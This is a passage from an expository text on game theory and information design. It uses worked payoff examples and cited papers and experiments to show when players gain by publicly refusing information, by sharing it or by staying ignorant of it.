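In every row, the informed player 1 does at least as well as the uninformed one, because an informed player 1 can always guess as if uninformed, and player 2, who can't tell the difference, will respond in the same way. When the look is public, player 2 knows that player 1 is informed, so player 1 can't count on the same response.

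The guarantee doesn't protect player 2, who loses the whole $3 when player 1 looks without being suspected. It also doesn't protect player 1 from suspicion. When p is 50%, a player 1 who hasn't looked gets $2, which is $1 less than if player 2 had been sure that player 1 hadn't looked. Neyman's result compares an informed player with an uninformed one at the same level of suspicion, so it doesn't cover what happens when suspicion rises.

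If player 1 can look for free and in secret, player 2's suspicion can't stay low. As long as there is some chance that player 2 will disagree, player 1 gains by looking, so player 2 should assume that player 1 has looked. Each then gets $2, the same as when player 1 looks publicly.

Charging enough for information can convince player 2 that player 1 doesn't have it. Suppose player 1 can buy a secret look for c dollars, and both players know the price. If c is more than 3, player 1 doesn't buy and each player expects $3. If c is between 0 and 3, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 buys the look with probability 1/3 and player 2 disagrees with probability c/3. Player 2 then expects $2, while player 1 expects 2 + c/3 dollars after paying for any look, and so does better when the look costs more.

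A seller of information can also profit from how the information affects a game. In an example from *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026), two investors don't know which of two firms will succeed. The seller gives them a free hint that points to the right firm two times in three. Each investor then expects a payoff of 2/3, and would pay 1/3 to learn which firm will succeed. The hint raises the price the seller can charge because it lowers the payoff investors can expect without buying.

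### Refusing information in public

A planner who designs recommendations usually assumes that players will receive them. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, drop this assumption. In their model, the planner first commits to an information structure, S. The players then decide simultaneously whether to look at their signals or ignore them. Everyone sees these decisions, and nobody can reverse them. A player could never gain by ignoring a signal if the others couldn't see it, because they would play the same way regardless.

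For every player to look, the information structure must satisfy a Look constraint for each player i:

Uᵢ(S) ≥ Wᵢ(S).

Here Uᵢ(S) is player i's expected payoff when everyone looks, and Wᵢ(S) is player i's expected payoff from refusing while the others look, in the resulting equilibrium that is worst for player i. Taneva and Wiseman use the worst equilibrium because they assume that the players settle on equilibria that suit the planner. The planner must satisfy these constraints as well as the obedience constraints. She can do so by raising Uᵢ(S) or lowering Wᵢ(S), but both depend on the same signals, so changing one often changes the other.

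In the main example, a government agency needs one of two internet systems, each equally likely, and publishes a report that lets bidders work out which one it needs. A small company can invest in one of the systems before bidding, and a large company chooses between a high and a low bid. The small company's payoff is listed first.

| | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
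| Small company invests in the right system | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Small company doesn't invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Small company invests in the wrong system | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

If both companies read the report, the small one does best by investing in the right system, whatever the large one bids. The large company therefore bids low and each gets 1, which is the outcome the agency wants.

If the small company publicly refuses to read the report, it does better by not investing, whatever the large company bids. Against a high bid, it would earn 2 by not investing and 1.5 on average by investing blindly. Against a low bid, it would earn 0 by not investing and −0.5 on average by investing blindly. The large company therefore bids high, and each gets 2. The Look constraint fails because the small company gets 1 by looking and 2 by refusing. Both companies gain from the refusal, but the agency gets neither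 low bids nor a system built for its needs.

The large company's own knowledge makes no difference here. If only the small company has read the report, the large one still expects the small one to invest in the right system and bids low. But the small company would get 3 instead of 2 if it could read the report in secret while the large one bid high, so a promise not to read the report would not be credible. Taneva and Wiseman suggest that the small company could instead submit its bid before the report comes out.

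Letting players refuse information can also hurt all of them. Taneva and Wiseman construct a game in which two identical players get their highest expected payoffs when both know the state. But each does better by refusing to learn it, whatever the other does. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both refuse, and both are worse off than if they had been forced to learn it.

### Two rules that no longer hold

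When players have to receive their signals, a planner never loses by holding back information until it is needed. Taneva and Wiseman show that she can lose by waiting if players may refuse their signals. In their example, two players each expect a payoff of 1.5 if neither knows the state, but the planner wants an outcome that gives each of them 1. She can achieve it by offering to tell both players the state at the start. If player 1 refuses, player 2, who knows the state, can limit player 1's payoff to 1, so player 1 gains nothing by refusing.

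This response would leave player 2 with only 0.5. Player 2 still accepts the information at the start, because player 2 expects player 1 to accept too and so doesn't expect to have to respond this way. If the planner instead offers to tell player 2 the state only after player 1 has refused to learn it, player 2 refuses as well, since each player expects 1.5 if neither knows. Player 1 foresees this and refuses at the start, so the planner's scheme fails.

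The other rule is that a planner can't gain from letting the players talk to each other, because she could have told them anything useful herself. Taneva and Wiseman's counterexample has these equilibrium payoffs:

| Who knows the state | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only player 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only player 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The planner wants both players to know the state. If she offers to show it to both, player 1 refuses, because player 1 gets 3 when only player 2 knows and 2 when both do. So she offers to show it only to player 1, who can share it with player 2. Player 1 gets 0 by refusing, since neither player then knows the state, 1 by looking without sharing, and 2 by looking and sharing. Player 1 therefore looks and shares, and player 2 is glad to be told.

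In the same table, informing only player 2 makes both players better off than informing neither. Player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 3 and player 2's from 0.5 to 2. This improvement depends on player 1 not knowing the state. But player 1 could get 4 instead of 3 by learning it in secret, so the improvement also depends on player 2 being sure that player 1 doesn't know it.

### When the better-informed player earns less

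An informed player can do badly for reasons other than being known to know. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study a game in which a player who knows the state perfectly earns less than one who knows little about it, because the better-informed player can't predict what the other will do.

Suppose two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. A player who doesn't invest gets nothing. θ is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. Player 1 knows θ, while player 2 only sees a signal that is bad when θ is −1, good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75.

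The game has only one equilibrium. Player 1 stays out when θ is −1 and invests when it is 2, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore does best to invest after a good signal and stay out after a bad one, however player 1 behaves when θ is 0.75. In that middle state, player 1 knows that player 2 will invest half the time. Investing gives player 1 an average of ½(0.75) + ½(−0.25) = 0.25, so player 1 invests.

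The players' payoffs differ only in the middle state. In that state, if player 2 has a good signal, both invest and each get 0.75. If player 2 has a bad signal, player 1 invests alone and loses 0.25, while player 2 gets nothing. Over all three states, player 1 expects 0.75 and player 2 expects 0.79.

Awaya and Krishna stress that this compares two players and doesn't measure the value of information to either. We can measure that value by changing what player 1 knows.

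| What player 1 knows | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| The state | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Player 2's signal, but not the state | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Learning the state helps player 1 a lot and doesn't hurt player 2. But player 1 would rather see player 2's crude signal, which shows exactly when player 2 will invest. Player 2 acts the same way in all three cases, so it makes no difference whether player 2 knows what player 1 has learned.

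The result depends on the value of θ in the middle state. If θ were below 1/2 in that state, player 1 would stay out, player 2 would sometimes invest alone, and player 1 would earn more. Awaya and Krishna prove that their result also holds when θ is normally distributed, provided the distribution is wide enough and player 2's signal switches from bad to good fairly sharply at a value of θ between 1/2 and 1.

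Player 1 could also tell player 2 the state. If both then invested when θ was 0.75, each player's expected payoff would be 0.92, so both would gain. But once both know that θ is 0.75, it is also an equilibrium for both to stay out, which would lower each player's expected payoff to 0.67.

### Would an informed player share?

*On Information Controls* gives an example in which sharing depends on how much the players' actions harm each other. The state ξ is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Player 1 knows it and player 2 doesn't. Each chooses a number, a₁ or a₂, and player i's payoff is

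aᵢ(ξ + a₁ + a₂) − 2aᵢ² − h·aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the other player's choice and h measures the harm it does.

Each player's best choice is the average of the value they expect ξ to have and the choice they expect the other player to make. If only player 1 knows ξ, player 1 chooses ξ/2 and player 2 chooses 0. Player 1's expected payoff is then 1/4 and player 2's is −h/4. If both know ξ, both choose ξ and each has an expected payoff of 1 − h. Player 1 therefore shares everything if h is below 3/4 and nothing if it is above. Sharing only part of the information never gives player 1 a higher expected payoff than the better of these two options.

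If h is below 4/3, player 2 gains from being told. Between 3/4 and 4/3, player 2 would like to know but player 1 won't say. Above 4/3, both prefer that player 2 stay ignorant. The paper assumes that player 2 can't refuse the information, but above 4/3 player 2 would refuse it publicly if that were allowed.

The last row of the table covers the same game when player 2 learns ξ without player 1 realising it.

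| Who knows ξ | Players 1 and 2 expect if h = 0.5 | Players 1 and 2 expect if h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 1 | 0.25, −0.13 | 0.25, −0.38 |
| Both, openly | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50, −0.50 |
| Both, but player 2 secretly | 0.34, 0.44 | −0.22, 0.19 |

When h is 1.5, an open leak hurts both players compared with informing only player 1. A secret leak hurts player 1 but helps player 2. Player 2 has the same information in both cases, so player 2's loss from an open leak comes from player 1 knowing about it. Player 1 responds to an open leak by doubling a₁, which hurts player 2 more than the information helps.

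When h is 0.5, player 2 gains from either kind of leak but prefers the open one, because player 1's stronger response now helps player 2 more than it hurts. Being known to know can therefore be an advantage, and player 2 would want to announce the leak.

*On Information Controls* also models an insider who can't trade and so deliberately tips off a friend who can. Using more of the inside information brings more legal risk, so the insider may pass on only part of it.

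In these examples, the listener can trust what the informed player reveals. If the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, both players may gain when the speaker knows less. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2025) show in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* that adding noise to a fully informed speaker's information can raise both players' equilibrium payoffs.

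### Would the ignorant player stay ignorant?

Several of the gains described earlier depend on a player not knowing something. For each, we can compare what that player would get by learning it openly with what they would get by learning it while the others still believed them ignorant.

| Player who is meant to stay ignorant | Ignorant | Openly informed | Secretly informed | Suspicion the arrangement can survive |
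|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in the card game | $3 | $2 | $6 | 1/3 |
| Player 3 in the coin game | 2 | 1 | 3 | None |
| The small company bidding for the contract | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| The follower in the fund game | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2/3 |
| A second investor, when one of three is informed | 9 | 10.8 | 10 | – |

In the first four rows, the player would choose ignorance if the others could see the choice, but would look at the information if the choice were hidden. These players need a way to prove that they don't have the information, but they don't need anyone to keep it from them.

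The last column shows the highest probability of a secret look at which the others would still play as if the player were ignorant. In the coin game, any suspicion makes the plan fail, because players 1 and 2 have only a weak incentive to follow the coin. With the payoffs of 2.1 suggested earlier, the plan could still work if the probability of a secret look were at most one in eleven. The fund game can work under much more suspicion. When m is 0.75, a leader who gives gets 1.5 if the follower copies her and 0.75 if he doesn't, compared with 1 if she keeps her money. So she is willing to give if there is at least a one-in-three chance that he hasn't looked and will copy her.

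These limits help only if looking in secret is difficult or expensive. If it isn't, the other players should assume the player has looked. The owner of a used car has this problem, because buyers won't believe someone who drives a car every day knows nothing about it. The small company and the two farmers can avoid this problem by committing before the information arrives. Taneva and Wiseman also mention online meetings, where the others can see who hasn't joined.

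In experiments, many people choose ignorance when others can see them do it. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with a bargaining game in which players A and B each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, each player got what they demanded, and otherwise both got nothing. Before A made a demand, B decided whether to see it before making their own. If A knows that B will see the demand, A can ask for 99 and expect B to settle for 1. If A knows that B won't see it, an equal split is the natural outcome.

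When A could see B's decision, B chose not to see the demand 71% of the time, compared with 18% when A couldn't. B could get the same information in both versions, so the difference came from whether A would know that B had it. People took time to learn this. When A could see the decision, the share of B players who chose ignorance rose from less than 40% at first to more than 85% by the end of the 15 rounds.

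The information in that experiment was about the other player's move. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) instead let people choose whether to learn which of two games they were playing, and told their partners about that choice. Participants recognised that giving up this information could make a partner more cooperative, and their choices matched the predictions for rational players.

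The second investor in the table wouldn't choose ignorance in either case, and would most like to learn the project's quality openly, because the first investor then reacts less strongly to it. An uninformed driver has no reason to choose ignorance either, so in both examples someone else has to limit who gets the information.
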